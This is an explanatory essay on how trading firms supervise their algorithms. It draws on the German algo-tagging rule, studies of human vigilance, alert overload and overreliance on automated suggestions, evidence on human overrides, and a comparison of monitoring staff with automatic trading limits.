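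Firms differed greatly in how they applied the rule. One had assigned only four numbers since it began complying, while another issued thousands a year. Some smaller firms complied barely or not at all. Markets Media's *German Regulator Warns on Algo Tagging*, published soon after the rule took effect, quotes Karsten Hiestermann, of the exchange supervisor in the state of Hesse, as saying that officials had underestimated the difficulties and that "the quality of surveillance suffered". A senior surveillance officer whom Coombs interviewed in 2015 was more positive and said the numbers made it easier to see how different firms' algorithms reacted to one another, so some of the early trouble may have passed.

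Coombs calls the findings tentative. He had no data on how many cases regulators had brought with the help of the numbers, and he recognised that they were unlikely to call their own rule a failure. The compliance officers had a similar interest in describing themselves as influential. Their accounts are good evidence that a legal duty can change who must answer to whom inside a firm, but they do not show that faults became rarer or that anyone stopped them sooner.

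### Attention, overreliance and alert overload

Psychologists have tested how well people supervise machines, though mostly outside finance. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people performed two tasks in a simulated aircraft while software monitored the engine gauges for them. When the software's reliability stayed constant, they became noticeably worse at spotting its failures after about 20 minutes. People whose software alternated between high and low reliability stayed more alert. People whose only task was to watch the gauges detected failures very well, however reliable the software was.

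That last result supports giving monitoring to dedicated staff. At Citigroup, the desk that took over the monitoring screen also served clients. But a trading algorithm can run for months without a serious fault, far longer than any experiment lasts, and a dedicated watcher with nothing to do may also lose concentration.

People can easily miss rare problems even when they are looking for them. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search for tools in images resembling luggage X-rays. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only 1 percent of the images did. Expecting to find nothing made them stop searching sooner. Monitoring staff are in a similar position when nearly all their alerts are harmless.

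People can also trust software too much. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82 percent correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80 and 20 percent. Experience reduced the effect of wrong suggestions but did not remove it. A firm whose junior employees monitor trading on a screen that labels most orders "normal" should expect them to accept the label.

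Adding more alerts can make this worse. Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied how 112 primary care clinicians responded to automatic reminders in patients' electronic records. The likelihood that a clinician would accept a reminder fell by about 30 percent with each additional reminder during a visit. At that rate, it would fall by more than 80 percent with five additional reminders. The clinicians with the most reminders may also have had the most complicated patients, so the reminders may not have caused all of the decline. Still, the finding is consistent with what happened at Citigroup, where staff received 284 alerts in six seconds and escalated none of them.

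These results suggest that the number of people watching may matter less than how the firm organises their work. Two people who share one screen may miss the same alert for the same reason. Grouping related alerts would probably help more than adding a third person.

### When people override an algorithm

Detecting a problem is useful only if the person who detects it then makes a better decision than the software. Some of the best field evidence comes from businesses that use algorithms to forecast demand. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies where staff could adjust the computer's figures. In three of the companies, the adjustments improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments tended to help more, while small ones often made forecasts less accurate. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones, which suggests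 that staff were too optimistic.

People probably make large adjustments when they have important information that is missing from the software, such as a planned promotion. They may make small ones to be seen doing something. A monitor could therefore make an algorithm's results worse by constantly trimming its orders, but may improve them by stepping in only for a clear reason.

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) ran a field experiment at a car-parts retailer, where merchants could override the recommendations of a data-driven tool. On average, the overrides reduced profitability by almost 6 percent. They lowered it for established products but raised it for growing ones, which had little sales history for the tool to learn from. The trading equivalent of a growing product might be a newly released algorithm or a market event with no close precedent.

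Stopping a trading system differs from overriding a stock forecast because the costs of different mistakes are more unequal. A monitor who wrongly halts one strategy usually costs the firm some profit or forces it to complete a hedge by hand, but one who wrongly lifts a block, as a Goldman Sachs employee did in 2013, can cause a far greater loss. A firm can therefore sensibly let many people stop an algorithm while requiring a second person to approve an order that a limit has blocked.

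### Why incidents and ordinary comparisons mislead

Published enforcement cases can make monitoring staff look useless even if they are very effective. Suppose 800 of 1,000 firms have a monitoring team, and having one cuts a firm's chance of a serious failure in a year from 4 percent to 2 percent. On average, 16 firms with a team and eight without one will fail that year. Someone who reads only the 24 enforcement notices will find that two-thirds of the failed firms had a team. To see the benefit, the reader would also have to count the firms that did not fail.

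The opposite error is to credit staff for every year with few recorded incidents. Staff may stop a fault within seconds, at so little cost that nobody records it, so their best work can be missing from the data. But a firm with good software may have few faults to catch. If it also employs a large team, as rich and careful firms often do, the team may get credit for results that came from the software.

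Researchers would need a great deal of data to separate these explanations by comparing losses. Suppose a serious fault hits 5 percent of firms a year and a monitoring team halves that. They would need ten years of records from about 90 firms with a team and 90 without to have a four in five chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Firms without a team would be hard to find in the European Union, because RTS 6 makes real-time monitoring compulsory. American firms can choose whether to have a team, but those without one probably differ from the others in other ways.

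Drills would be much quicker. Airport security systems insert fictional weapons into X-ray images to test whether screeners notice them. A trading firm could insert fictional faults into its monitoring screens in the same way, without sending any orders. It could then randomly assign shifts to different arrangements, such as one watcher versus two, or separate versus grouped alerts. If staff catch 60 percent of the faults under one arrangement and 80 percent under another, about 80 drills under each would probably be enough to detect the difference. At three drills a week, that would take about a year.

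Such an experiment would measure detection, response time and false alarms, but not losses. Expecting drills may also make staff more attentive, which would benefit the firm running them but make the results a poor guide to other firms.

### The case for staff and the case for limits

One argument for dedicated staff is that a limit can only catch faults that someone anticipated. At Two Sigma, altered models produced trades of ordinary size for nearly two years. At Citigroup in 2021, the automatic check had stopped working, and it took people at the exchange to notice the resulting orders. Staff who compare several sources of information can ask why a strategy is behaving oddly even if it has broken no limit.

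Monitoring staff also need the power to act on what they find. The bank studies are at least consistent with the idea that the standing of oversight staff matters more than their mere presence, and Coombs's interviews show how a legal duty can give them that standing. A person with authority can stop a system before its designers have agreed on the cause of a fault, and can question a code change before release, when a mistaken objection causes only an hour's delay. On this view, a firm with a poorly performing team has reason to give it better information and more authority, because cutting the team would leave the firm with no way to deal with the faults its limits miss.

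Supporters of automatic limits can reply that this would mean paying for a benefit nobody has measured. A firm can test a limit immediately by sending it an order that is too large. The limit responds the same way throughout a holiday shift, and it acts before the money is lost. In the invented firm with five faults a year, a limit that stopped each fault after ten seconds would reduce the yearly loss from $3.75 million to about $42,000, far more than any plausible improvement in staffing would save.

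The comparison favours limits over monitoring staff for large, fast errors in size, price or repetition. It favours them less for slow faults, or for faults that stay within every limit, because the ten-second figure assumes that the limit detects the problem. People also have to set the limits, test them and notice when they have become too loose. Firms could therefore use some of their monitoring budget for staff who spend part of the day trying to get bad orders past the firm's own controls. These staff would have more to do than someone watching a quiet screen, and each attempt would either confirm that a limit works or reveal a gap before a real bad order gets through.
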